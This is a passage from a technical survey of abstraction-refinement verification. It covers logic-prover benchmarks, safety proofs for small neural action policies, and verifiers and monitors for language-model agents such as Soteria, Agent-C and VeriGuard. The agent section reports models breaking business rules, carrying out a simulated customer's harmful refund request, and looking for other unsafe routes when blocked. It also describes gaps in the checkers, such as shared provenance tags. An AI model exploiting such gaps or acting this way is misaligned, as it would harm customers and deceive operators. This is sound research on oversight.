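Teucke and Weidenbach tested the loop by running SPASS-AR for up to an hour on each of the 4,130 problems without equality in version 7.0.0 of the TPTP. These are general logic problems from areas such as puzzles, geometry and software verification, and none involves an agent's plan.

| | Problems | Solved | Solved without refinement | Average refinements per solved problem |
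|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | 3,075 | 1,803 (59%) | 994 | 10.1 |
| Satisfiable | 927 | 484 (52%) | 409 | 2.9 |
| All | 4,130 | 2,277 (55%) | 1,403 | 8.5 |

The published figures do not add up exactly. The two kinds of solved problem sum to 2,287, ten more than the stated total, and the paper counts 1,824 unsolved problems, although subtracting its totals gives 1,853. These differences are too small to affect the conclusions below. Another 128 problems are in neither of the first two rows, presumably because nobody knew whether they were satisfiable.

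In a violation encoding, a satisfiable problem corresponds to a safe plan. SPASS-AR solved 409 of the satisfiable problems in the first round, before any refinement, and only 75 more by refining. So on satisfiable problems, it usually either showed satisfiability with the first loosening or failed to show it within the hour. It found 809 contradictions by refining. The problems it solved by refining took a median of ten refinements.

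An hour is too short to tell a run that would never end from a slow one, but occurrence conflicts give some indication. SPASS-AR met at least one in 198 of the problems it solved (9%) and in 755 of those it did not (41%). All 198 solved problems were unsatisfiable. It met an occurrence conflict in 129 of the satisfiable problems, about one in seven, and solved none of them. After an occurrence conflict, the loop is therefore unlikely to clear the plan, although it may still find a violation.

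SPASS-AR had no occurrence conflicts in 71% of the satisfiable problems it failed to solve, so they do not explain most of these failures. The failures may be partly due to the program being a prototype. After each refinement, it discards everything it has derived and starts again. Teucke and Weidenbach suggest keeping the clauses that the refinement does not affect.

They also measured how far each problem was from the decidable fragment, by counting the loosening steps that could change the answer.

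| Loosening steps that could change the answer | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 718 | 91% |
| 4 to 20 | 1,288 | 55% |
| 21 to 200 | 1,566 | 32% |
| more than 200 | 469 | 86% |

The table omits problems that were too large for SPASS-AR to measure. As expected, the success rate falls with distance until the last row. Teucke and Weidenbach call that result surprising and do not explain it. Of the problems solved at that distance, 99% were unsatisfiable, so these may be large clause sets with a contradiction among a few simple clauses, in which case most of the loosening would not matter. The last row gives little reason to expect success on a safe plan.

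Refinement can go on forever even when a problem is close to the fragment. The loop never ends on the own-store template, which is one loosening step away. A distance of zero guarantees only that the first answer is final, and SPASS-AR still failed on 21 of the 341 problems at that distance. Most of those 21 were large problems without variables, which suit a propositional solver better.

The other provers did better under the same conditions:

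| Prover | Solved | Problems that only SPASS-AR solved, of the two |
|---|---|---|
| SPASS-AR | 2,277 (55%) | |
| SPASS 3.9 | 2,852 (69%) | 133 |
| Vampire 4.1 | 3,152 (76%) | 116 |
| iProver 2.7 | 3,565 (86%) | 16 |
| iProver 2.7, Inst-Gen only | 3,433 (83%) | 19 |

Vampire and iProver are portfolio provers, which run several methods on each problem. That explains only part of their lead, since iProver solved almost as many problems with Inst-Gen alone.

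It is unknown how well these rates would carry over to agents. More than a quarter of the problems are in the TPTP's category of artificial problems with no particular subject. SPASS-AR solved 71% of those and 49% of the rest. In software verification, probably the category closest to agent plans, it solved all 16 satisfiable problems but only 27% of the unsatisfiable ones. An agent's specification can lead to occurrence conflicts whenever a constraint relates a thing to something built from it, such as an agent to its sub-agent or a time step to the next one.

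### Refining from the other side

Inst-Gen, the under-approximating method behind iProver, settles the own-store question at once. It begins by replacing every variable with the same constant, ⊥:

```
→ Reads(⊥, ⊥)
Reads(⊥, spawn(⊥)) →
```

A propositional solver treats these as two unrelated atoms and makes one true and the other false. Inst-Gen then puts the variables back and checks whether that choice is still consistent. The choice now makes every instance of Reads(*x*, *x*) true and every instance of Reads(*y*, spawn(*y*)) false. No atom is an instance of both, so there is no clash, and the prover reports that the clauses are satisfiable. If there had been a clash, Inst-Gen would have added the clashing instances to the propositional problem and tried again. Because Inst-Gen compares the original atoms, it preserves the requirement that both positions in Reads(*x*, *x*) be the same.

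Inst-Gen also runs forever on some problems, however. One is the line of agents that alternate between writing and checking, which FO-AR settled without any refinement. Inst-Gen describes a model by a finite list of atoms and negated atoms, so one of them must have the deepest nesting. If that atom is Writer(spawn⁵(*x*)), for example, the model classifies every agent from the fifth generation down the same way. Those agents alternate, so the model is wrong about half of them. The prover then adds a deeper atom, and the same problem recurs.

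Finite model finders instead look for a model with one object, then two, then three. They can also settle the own-store question, since it has a model with two agents, each of which reads its own store and is the other's sub-agent. This makes each agent its own grandparent, which is impossible for real agents but allowed by the clauses. If the author adds clauses to rule this out, such as spawn(spawn(*x*)) ≈ *x* →, the finder needs a larger model, and the search typically slows down as models grow.

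Teucke and Weidenbach combined these weaknesses in a problem that defeated every prover they tried except their own:

```
P(x, y) → P(x, z), P(z, y)
→ P(a, a)
P(f(a), y) →
P(f(f(x)), y) → P(x, y)
P(x, y) → P(f(f(x)), y)
f(x) ≈ x →
f(f(x)) ≈ x →
   ...
f²⁰(x) ≈ x →
```

The first clause is a trap for superposition, the extension of resolution to equations that SPASS and Vampire use. Together with P(*a*, *a*), it yields

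```
→ P(a, z₁), P(z₁, a)
→ P(a, z₁), P(z₁, z₂), P(z₂, a)
→ P(a, z₁), P(z₁, z₂), P(z₂, z₃), P(z₃, a)
```

and so on. None of these clauses makes another redundant, because each atom shares a variable with the next. Loosening gives every position its own variable, and then the first clause implies all the longer ones, so the search stops.

The next four clauses contain the alternating pattern that defeats Inst-Gen. The last twenty state that applying f up to twenty times never leads back to the starting point, so any model has at least 21 objects. The MSL fragment permits these equations, and they don't affect FO-AR's search.

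SPASS-AR found the clauses satisfiable in under a second. SPASS, Vampire, iProver and Darwin, a prover that also represents models by finite lists of atoms, each ran for more than an hour without an answer. The result was the same for another problem, in which three alternating patterns with periods of two, three and five force any finite model to have at least 30 objects. Teucke and Weidenbach built these problems themselves. In the TPTP, SPASS-AR could solve only 16 problems that iProver could not. These results support adding FO-AR to a portfolio, as Teucke and Weidenbach also propose, rather than relying on it alone.

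### Later refinement loops and prover competitions

iProver has also acquired abstraction refinement of a more general kind, to deal with a different difficulty. Some clause sets, such as those taken from large knowledge bases, have so many axioms that the prover gets lost among them. Lopez Hernandez and Korovin (2017), in *Towards an Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Reasoning with Large Theories*, proposed over-approximations, under-approximations and a combination of the two. Leaving out axioms, for example, is an under-approximation, because a contradiction among some of the clauses is also a contradiction among all of them. A follow-up, *An abstraction-refinement framework for reasoning with large theories* (2018), describes an implementation in iProver and tests on the TPTP.

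*EPR-based k-induction with CEGAR* (Khasidashvili, Korovin and Tsarkov) applies iProver's loop to circuits. The task resembles checking a plan with a fixed number of steps. To look for an error within *n* steps, the usual method makes *n* + 1 copies of every signal in the circuit, one for each moment, and gives them all to a propositional solver. iProver makes a copy only when its loop needs one, so the propositional problems can be much smaller. The clauses belong to a decidable fragment called EPR (effectively propositional), which has no functions and therefore only finitely many terms, so the loop can't keep producing deeper terms as it does with spawn.

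SPASS-AR does not appear in the two most recent editions of CASC, the annual competition for automated provers. In the 2025 results on the TPTP website, Vampire 5.0 solved 91 of 100 first-order theorems without equality, the prover E solved 76, and iProver 75. SPASS-SCL, a newer prover from Weidenbach's group, solved 11. These percentages can't be compared with those from 2020, because the competition mostly leaves out problems that nearly all provers can solve and allows much less time.

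Theorems correspond to unsatisfiable clause sets, whereas abstraction refinement by over-approximation is most useful for satisfiable ones. The 2026 ATP system competition brought back a division for satisfiable first-order problems, with a separate category for those without equality (Sutcliffe, *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, 2026). Its entrants included Vampire, iProver, E and the finite model finder Mace4, while SPASS-SCL entered only the division for theorems. Vampire won every division for the second year in a row, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026).

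## Where has the loop already been used to check action policies?

Researchers have used abstraction refinement to check both trained neural networks and handwritten rules. They group states, as Clarke and colleagues did, instead of loosening clauses.

Most of the work on trained policies comes from Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and their co-authors at Saarland University. Their policies are neural networks that take the current state as input and score every action. The agent carries out the action with the highest score.

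### Abstract states and the network

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced the method, policy predicate abstraction, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022). A state assigns each integer variable a value between a lower and an upper limit. A predicate is a test on those values, such as *x* = 7 or *x* ≤ *y*. An abstract state assigns true or false to every predicate and stands for all the states that match.

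An agent pays one-dollar refunds from an account. The balance is *x* and the reserve that must stay in the account is *y*. Both are whole numbers from 0 to 5, so there are 36 states. The agent can pay, which requires *x* ≥ 1 and lowers *x* by 1, or wait, which changes nothing. A state is unsafe if *x* < *y*. Every run starts with *x* = 3 and *y* at most 2.

The policy is a network small enough to read. It gives paying the score *x* and waiting the score 2.5, so the agent pays whenever *x* is 3 or more. The policy is safe even though the network ignores the reserve, because the agent pays once, reaches *x* = 2, and waits from then on.

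With the single predicate *x* < *y*, there are two abstract states. For an arrow labelled "pay" to lead from the safe one to the unsafe one, a single state has to meet all of these conditions:

```
x ≥ y                 it belongs to the first abstract state
x ≥ 1                 the environment permits the payment
x′ = x − 1, x′ < y    the payment leads to the second abstract state
x > 2.5               the policy chooses to pay
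```

Ordinary predicate abstraction leaves out the last line. Here *x* = *y* = 3 meets all four conditions, so the arrow exists.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver answers such questions by searching for values that satisfy a set of constraints. For a real network, the last line becomes a constraint for every neuron. The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU therefore has two cases for the solver to consider, and a network with 128 of them has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations.

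To avoid most of this work, Vinzent and colleagues first solve an easier problem in which the variables can be real numbers. They use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If no real numbers satisfy the constraints, no integers do either, and there is no arrow. If Marabou returns a fraction, such as *x* = 3.4, the program runs Marabou again with *x* ≤ 3 and with *x* ≥ 4, and continues until it finds integers or runs out of cases.

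Each question concerns one decision, so it contains one copy of the network. Bounded model checking, an older method, describes a whole run in a single formula, so it needs a copy of the network for every step.

In the 2022 version, a person had to supply the predicates. If there are too few, each abstract state covers so many inputs that questions about the network take a long time to answer, while too many predicates make the number of abstract states grow very large.

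### Two ways for a path to fail

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice of predicates in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Their program starts with no predicates and looks for an abstract path to an unsafe state. If it finds one, it checks whether a real run can follow the same sequence of actions.

**The environment may not allow the path.** The program first leaves out the policy and uses an SMT solver to look for a start state from which these actions are possible and lead to an unsafe state. This takes little compute because the network isn't involved. If no such state exists, the program finds the first condition on the path that no run can meet, which is either an action's requirement or the unsafe condition at the end. It adds this condition as a predicate, together with a version for each earlier step, called the weakest precondition.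 For example, *x* < *y* is true after a payment exactly when *x* − 1 < *y* is true before it. With these predicates, the abstraction can track the condition along the whole path.

**The policy may choose another action.** If the solver does find a run, the program feeds each state in the run to the network. If the network picks the expected action every time, the violation is real. Otherwise, the policy picks a different action in some state *s*, even though the environment would allow the expected one. The abstract path includes this step only because the policy picks the expected action in another state *w* that has the same answers to all the predicates. The program therefore adds predicates that separate *s* from *w*, a technique called witness splitting. For each variable whose value is lower in *s*, it adds the test "less than the value in *w*", and for each variable whose value is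 higher, "greater than the value in *w*". It traces these tests back along the path too.

The refund agent needs both kinds of refinement:

| Round | Abstract path to an unsafe state | Why no run follows it | New predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the start itself | no start state has x < y | x < y |
| 2 | pay | environment: one payment leaves x = 2, and y is at most 2 | x − 1 < y |
| 3 | pay, pay | policy: it waits after the first payment | x < 3, y < 3, x − 1 < 3 |
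| 4 | none | | |

In round 3, the environment does allow a violation. From *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, two payments lead to *x* = 1, which is below the reserve. But the network would not make the second payment, because the state after the first is (2, 2), where waiting has the higher score. The abstract path used another state with *x* = *y*, such as (3, 3), where the network does pay. Both numbers are lower in (2, 2), so the program adds *x* < 3 and *y* < 3, and traces the first back to *x* − 1 < 3. The reserve never changes, so *y* < 3 stays true throughout every run. To get below the reserve, the agent would have to pay when *x* = *y*, but *x* is then at most 2 and the policy waits. No abstract path to a violation remains, so the policy is safe.

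Vinzent and colleagues also tried a blunter rule, concretization exclusion, which separates *s* from every other state. Here it would add *x* ≤ 1, *x* ≥ 3, *y* ≤ 1 and *y* ≥ 3. Two of these make the same distinctions as before and the other two are useless.

Even witness splitting adds unnecessary predicates in this example, since the network doesn't use *y*. The predicates *x* < 3 and *x* − 1 < 3 would have been enough. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this by identifying which variables affect the network's decision and splitting only on those. This sometimes made the loop faster, but no version was consistently best.

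### Why the loop ends

The program examines only one run for each sequence of actions. If the policy departs from that run, the program treats the path as spurious, even though a run from another start state might still follow the sequence to a violation. To rule this out, the program would need a formula with a copy of the network for every step, which the method is meant to avoid.

Vinzent and colleagues prove that, even with this shortcut, the loop always ends with the right answer. They reason that a real violation always has a matching abstract path, so the program can't declare the policy safe while a violation exists. Every refinement also splits a group of states, as in the loop of Clarke and colleagues, so the loop must end. The refund agent, with its 36 states, needs at most 35 refinements.

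The argument depends on the variables having limits. FO-AR could split the own-store template forever, but a variable that counts generations of sub-agents up to 5 leaves only six cases. The guarantee is little help in predicting running time, since ten variables with ten values each already give ten billion states.

### What the 2023 program could prove

Vinzent and colleagues tested the program on 27 policies for three kinds of planning problem. In Blocksworld, the agent stacks blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides tiles around a grid, and certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Each policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The program had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each policy.

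The table gives the results with witness splitting for 15 of the policies. The other 12 solve the same block and tile problems but also take the cost of each move into account.

| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 seconds | safe, 13 seconds | safe, 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | safe, 4 minutes | safe, 5 minutes | safe, 99 minutes |
| 8 blocks | safe, 8 hours | no answer | no answer |
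| 8-puzzle | unsafe, 5 minutes | safe, 11 hours | safe, 12 hours |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 second | unsafe, 64 seconds | unsafe, 1 second |

Across all 27 policies, the program proved 14 safe, found violations in 6 and reached no answer on 7.

For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its methods. Five of the six can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe. nuXmv found a violation in all six unsafe policies, sometimes much sooner than the new program did. On the unsafe 8-puzzle policy in the table, its fastest method took 17 seconds. But on the smallest Transport network, its fastest method took four minutes, while the new program took about one second.

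nuXmv has no special support for neural networks, so the comparison shows mainly that a network needs specialised treatment. Two of the nuXmv methods that failed to prove anything safe were themselves abstraction-refinement loops with predicates. The loop alone was therefore not enough. It needed questions about single decisions and a solver designed for networks.

The search order also mattered. The program first explores the abstract states that agree with the unsafe condition on the most predicates. On one policy for eight blocks, this ordering reduced the time from eight hours to under three minutes. Without the ordering, the program solved seven fewer problems.

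### Policies that are safe because they are stuck

The 2023 networks could pick an action that was impossible in the current state, such as moving a block with another block on top of it. This ended the run, so a policy could pass the test by getting stuck before it did any harm.

Developers usually prevent this by letting the agent choose only among the actions that are possible. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added such a filter to the verifier and checked the same policies again. Both 8-puzzle policies listed as safe in the table turned out to be unsafe with the filter. The 2023 proofs were correct, but they covered only agents that stop after an impossible choice. An agent that tries its next-best action instead needs its own proof.

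The filter makes the solver's task harder because the solver now has to show that each alternative to the policy's chosen action either has a lower score or is impossible. Checking the smallest network for four blocks took more than two hours with a straightforward encoding. Vinzent and Hoffmann reduced this to 17 seconds, mostly by splitting large "or" conditions into smaller ones and deleting parts made redundant by the rest of the question. The same network took 5 seconds without the filter.

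They also changed the definition of safety so that a run ends when the agent reaches its goal. Under the earlier definition, a policy could count as unsafe because of something that happened after the task was finished.

### From yes or no to a probability

When actions can fail at random, a violation may be possible but very unlikely. The 2023 program treated every random outcome as possible, regardless of its probability. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, instead check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a given limit. They assume the worst case wherever the environment allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities.

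A single path is usually no longer enough for a counterexample, so the program has to collect paths until their probabilities add up to more than the limit. Any of these paths can fail because of the environment or the policy, as before. But a set of paths can also fail when every path in it is real. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the program has found two paths with probability 0.2 each. If one requires the refund agent to start with a reserve of 1 and the other a reserve of 2, their probabilities can't be added, because no single start allows both paths. The program then adds the predicate *y* ≤ 1 to separate the two starts.

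The program can also approximate the worst-case probability of an unsafe state. Merging states can never lower this probability, so each abstraction gives an upper bound, while a set of real paths from a common start gives a lower bound. The program refines the abstraction until the bounds are at most 0.05 apart. For one policy for four blocks, with 64 neurons per layer, it took about two hours to show that the probability is between 0.17 and 0.19.

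It closed the gap in this way for 16 of 32 policies. For 10 of those 16, the probability was at least 0.95, which in effect proves that the policy is bad. The other six had probabilities between 0.17 and 0.41. Of the 16 policies it did not finish, 10 ended with a range from 0.1 to 1, which is too wide to be much use to an operator. These results don't contradict the earlier proofs of safety, because Vinzent and colleagues had changed the problems so that chance affected safety, for instance by having blocks drop onto the table at random.

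They also tried five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers. Only Storm solved a single problem, which took it 180 seconds. The new program solved the same problem in less than 80 seconds.

### What limits the size of the policies

The largest networks in any of these experiments had 128 hidden neurons, while a large language model has billions of parameters and takes text as input instead of a short list of bounded numbers. The loop has to check a great many arrows, and each check is harder with a larger network.

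The number of predicates is another limit, because each new one can double the number of abstract states. In 2023, the program rarely got beyond about 80 predicates, although two of its successful proofs used more than 120.

In the probabilistic version, collecting paths can become the main bottleneck. For 8 of the 32 policies, the program had to handle sets of more than 10,000 paths, and it ran out of time or memory on 6 of those. The filter for impossible actions made this worse because it tended to produce many paths with tiny probabilities. The program did not finish on 9 of the 13 policies with the filter.

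In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues extended the method from neural network policies to policies that combine many decision trees.

### Access rules and what agents can infer

Rules written by people are easier to read than a neural network, but their consequences can be just as hard to foresee. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2013) studies rules that determine who may read or change which data. These rules limit which actions an agent may take, while an action policy selects the next one.

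Their example is a system for reviewing conference papers. Alice has submitted a paper and is also on the committee. She can see how many papers each reviewer has and which papers they are, except for her own. If Bob has five papers and Alice can see only four of them, she can work out that Bob is reviewing hers, even though no rule lets her read that fact.

To detect such leaks, Koleini and colleagues define an agent as knowing a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent as the current one. The system contains a fixed list of people and papers, so a finite number of true-or-false variables describes it.

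As in Kurshan's localization reduction, the abstraction at first keeps only a few variables, here those that appear in the property to be checked, and hides the rest. It permits an action whenever some values of the hidden variables would permit it. After a false counterexample, the program makes some of the hidden variables visible, and in the worst case it ends up with the full, finite system.

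Counterexamples to properties about knowledge can branch. For example, a property might require that whenever *p* is true, either the agent knows *p* or *q* stays true from then on. A counterexample needs a state where *p* is true and both alternatives fail. One branch leads from this state to a later one where *q* is false. The other leads to a state that looks the same to the agent but where *p* is false. The program must also find a run that reaches this second state.

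The program replays each branch in the usual way, but the whole tree can be impossible even when each branch is possible on its own. In an example from Koleini and colleagues, one branch requires a hidden variable to be true at the fork and the other requires it to be false. The program therefore works backward along each branch to find which states at the fork can complete it. If no state can complete all the branches, the counterexample is spurious.

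This automatic method works for properties that require an agent to know something. It is unreliable for secrecy properties, such as the requirement that Alice does *not* know who reviews her paper, because hiding variables makes more states look alike, so agents seem to know less than they really do. The simplified system may therefore have no leak even when the real system has one. Koleini and colleagues handle some properties of this kind with a separate, interactive form of refinement.

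### A robot that looks for a missing person

In *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies*, Saribatur and Eiter (2018) checked a policy written in answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, a programmer writes rules, and a solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of facts that the rules support. Here, each answer set describes one possible run.

The policy controls a robot that searches a grid for a missing person. If the robot sees the person, it goes to them. Otherwise it goes to the farthest point it can consider from its current position. The robot doesn't know in advance where the obstacles are, and the question is whether it always finds the person. This is a goal to reach rather than a danger to avoid, so a counterexample is a run in which the robot never finds the person. A grid of 64 by 64 cells has more than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states, and a direct search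 for a counterexample ran out of time or memory.

Saribatur and Eiter simplify the program by leaving out some kinds of facts and by merging values, for example by replacing all the cells with four regions (north-west, north-east, south-west and south-east). If a rule applies to only some cells in a merged region, the simplified rule lets the solver choose whether its conclusion is true, so that no real run is lost.

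In their example, the simplified program produces a run in which the robot stays in the north-west, moves to the north-east, and then stays there without finding the person. When they replay it on the full grid, the last move fails. From the north-east, the policy would send the robot back to the north-west, since that is farther away. The simplified program had dropped the distances, so it allowed the robot to stay in the north-east.

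As with neural policies, a replay can fail either because the policy picks no matching action or because the action it picks does not lead to the next abstract state. In the example, Saribatur and Eiter removed the false run by restoring a rough version of the distance, which records only whether a point is at least half the grid's width away. They chose this detail by hand, using hints from the failed replay, and left automatic refinement to later work.

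## What do verifiers for language-model agents check today?

Language models are far too large for the verification methods that researchers have used on small policy networks. Verifiers for language-model agents therefore check the model's output rather than the model itself. That output can be a whole plan, the next tool call, or a rule for which calls to allow.

### How Soteria checks a plan

Soteria, the system of He and colleagues, checks a plan before the agent makes any calls, and later checks each call as well. A language model that acts as the planner receives a request, such as cancelling reservation RES123, and writes a plan in a small programming language. This is the flawed plan that leaves out the check for flown flights:

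```
LOOKUP        look up the booking               → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     compute the hours since booking   → CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hours ≤ 24                     → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                         → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     cancel the booking                → DONE
```

He and colleagues call a plan of this form a guarded transition system. Each stage makes at most one tool call.

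Soteria turns the plan into checks for Dafny, a program verifier that uses the SMT solver Z3. The checks use Σ, the formula for the values the agent could have at a stage. Preconditions must follow from Σ. To ensure progress, Σ must be satisfiable at every stage, since otherwise no run could reach that stage, and at least one guard must be true whenever Σ is true. The plan above passes all these checks. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent stuck, and Soteria would reject the plan.

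For rules about the order of calls, Soteria adds some bookkeeping that exists only in the proof. It consists of a step counter and a log for each tool that a rule mentions. At every final stage, Dafny must prove that the logs obey the rules. The rule about flown flights becomes

```
for every i < length(cancels)
  there is a j < length(checks) with
    checks[j].step   < cancels[i].step
    checks[j].rid    = cancels[i].rid
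    checks[j].result = true
```

The flawed plan fails this proof because its log of checks is empty. Soteria reports the failed rule to the planner, which can retry up to eight times.

Some rules restrict where a value can come from. The airline requires the agent to take refund amounts from the booking record, because a language model might make up a plausible number. Soteria therefore records which tools contributed to each variable. If the plan computes the refund as the price minus a fee, and the price came from Get-Resv, the refund also carries the tag "Get-Resv". If the plan sets the refund to $200 directly, the refund has no tag and the proof fails.

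All calls to the same tool share one tag, so a plan could look up two bookings and refund the first at the price of the second. This plan passes under He and colleagues' definitions because the refund carries the right tag and the plan did look up the right booking.

Long plans are hard for planners to get right, so Soteria also has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations. A larger plan can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the verifier then relies on the sub-plan's contract without examining the sub-plan's steps. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed every check when the planner could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not.

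### Following the plan

A second language-model component, the executor, carries out the plan. Soteria gives it the remaining steps as a flowchart and removes branches as results arrive. For example, if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, Soteria removes the branch that cancels it.

The executor can still call any tool, so a monitor checks every call it proposes against the log, without a solver.

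The monitor can't prevent every violation in this way. If a rule depends on the result of the call itself, the monitor can test it only after the tool has run. The monitor also can't enforce a rule that requires a later action, such as reading back a file. A verified plan helps with this second kind of rule, because Dafny has already proved that every path through the plan includes the required action.

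Soteria also has a strict mode, which limits the executor to the calls the plan permits at the current stage. For example, the customer might ask the agent to cancel RES123 and look up RES456. If the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup of RES456, even though the lookup is harmless and the monitor would allow it.

### What the experiments measured

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer, and 43 that involved files, documents and terminals. They wrote 98 rules for these tasks. For comparison, they ran each model with no safeguard and with three other safeguards. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule. "Best other" is the best result without Soteria.

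| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best other | Retail: Soteria | Files: best other | Files: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 | 60 | 20 | 35 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 62 | 39 | 46 | 2 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 70 | 32 | 56 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 88 | 47 | 90 | 12 | 19 |

With Soteria, no model broke a rule in any task. He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, so the number of completed tasks is more informative than the lack of violations.

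Much of the gain on the retail tasks probably came from having a plan to follow. Without a safeguard, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human employee. It did this in 23 tasks that required it to make a change, such as exchanging an item. With Soteria, it made the required change every time.

On the file tasks, the rules lowered Opus's completion rate from 30% without a safeguard to 19% with Soteria. The 30% includes runs in which Opus broke a rule.

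To find out which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| with verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| with sub-plans too | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| with the monitor too | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

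Verification alone removed only three violations for each model. A proof about a plan does not help if the executor departs from it, and Soteria also used some plans that it had only partly verified. The monitor removed all remaining violations and increased success more than the other two parts combined.

This experiment does not show how well the monitor would do without a verified plan. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, an earlier monitor. He and colleagues translated the same rules for AgentSpec and ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing Soteria's planner three retries instead of eight. Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of the tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. AgentSpec still let through about four violations per run.

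Planning also costs money, because Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation. An airline task using Opus cost $0.80 on average with Soteria and $0.32 without a safeguard.

### Asking a solver about the next call

Other systems don't use a plan and check only the agent's next call. Searching the log is enough to check many rules, but not those that depend on what the agent does later.

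*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system for such rules. Its rule language has a few basic forms. "Before" requires one call to precede another, as in the rule about flown flights. "After" requires one call to follow another, as in a rule that an agent must close any file it opens.

Agent-C allows a proposed call if some continuation of the log after that call would satisfy all the rules. It translates the log and the rules into first-order logic and uses Z3 to check whether such a continuation exists. Stricter checks would fail on a rule that every opened file must be closed. Requiring the log to satisfy the rule already would block the agent from opening any file, because the call that closes it comes later. Requiring every possible continuation to satisfy the rule would also block it, because the agent could always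 forget to close the file.

Z3 can assume any future calls that would satisfy the rules, so a positive answer means only that the agent can still comply. If the agent tries to finish while the file is open, Agent-C ends the session with an error and leaves the file open. Kamath and colleagues prove that the agent obeys every rule in sessions that end without such an error.

If the answer is no, the agent has to propose something else. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard just the rejected call and let the model continue from the text before it. With a model that runs on a company's servers, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B, which completed 42% of the retail tasks when Agent-C discarded just the rejected call and 37% when it resent the whole prompt.

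They tested Agent-C on 165 airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark that He and colleagues used. With Agent-C, the agents obeyed the rules in every task. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed them in 70% of the airline tasks and 93% of the retail tasks. Sonnet's success rate was also higher with Agent-C, rising from 42% to 44% on the airline tasks and from 77% to 80% on the retail tasks. In another 17 retail tasks, a simulated customer tried to make the agent break the rules, for instance by sending a refund to a different account. Sonnet carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

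Blocking unsafe actions does not always help an agent complete its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax and caution that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

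Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, also use Z3 before each call, but to check rules about facts, such as the customer's membership level or the time of booking, rather than rules about the order of calls. A language model extracts these values from the conversation. Z3 then checks whether the rules, the values and the statement "this call is permitted" can all be true together. If they can, the call goes ahead. If not, the agent receives the conflicting statements and may revise its plan up to three times.

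This way of asking the question gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. Consider a rule that permits cancellation within 24 hours of booking:

```
Within24 → Permitted
```

For a booking that is 26 hours old, Within24 is false, and the rule does not determine whether Permitted is true. Z3 can therefore set Permitted to true, and the checker allows the cancellation. One of the encodings that Winston and colleagues tried had this flaw, and they had to add the missing prohibition. A checker could instead allow a call only if the rules *prove* that it is permitted. That would block this cancellation, but also harmless calls that the rules don't cover.

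Winston and colleagues tested their checker with GPT-4.1 on the 50 airline tasks. With the checker, the share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer valid changes. Overall success rose only slightly, though the agent became more consistent. Its chance of succeeding in all four attempts was 26% lower than its chance of succeeding in one, compared with 40% lower without the checker.

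### Proving the rule correct

A monitor is itself a program and may contain mistakes, so *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the monitor before the agent starts work.

An operator describes a rule in plain language, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A language model turns it into a Python function that allows or denies an action. The model also writes conditions that the function must satisfy, such as that every recipient of an allowed email belongs to the company. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, then tries to prove that the function satisfies the conditions for all inputs.

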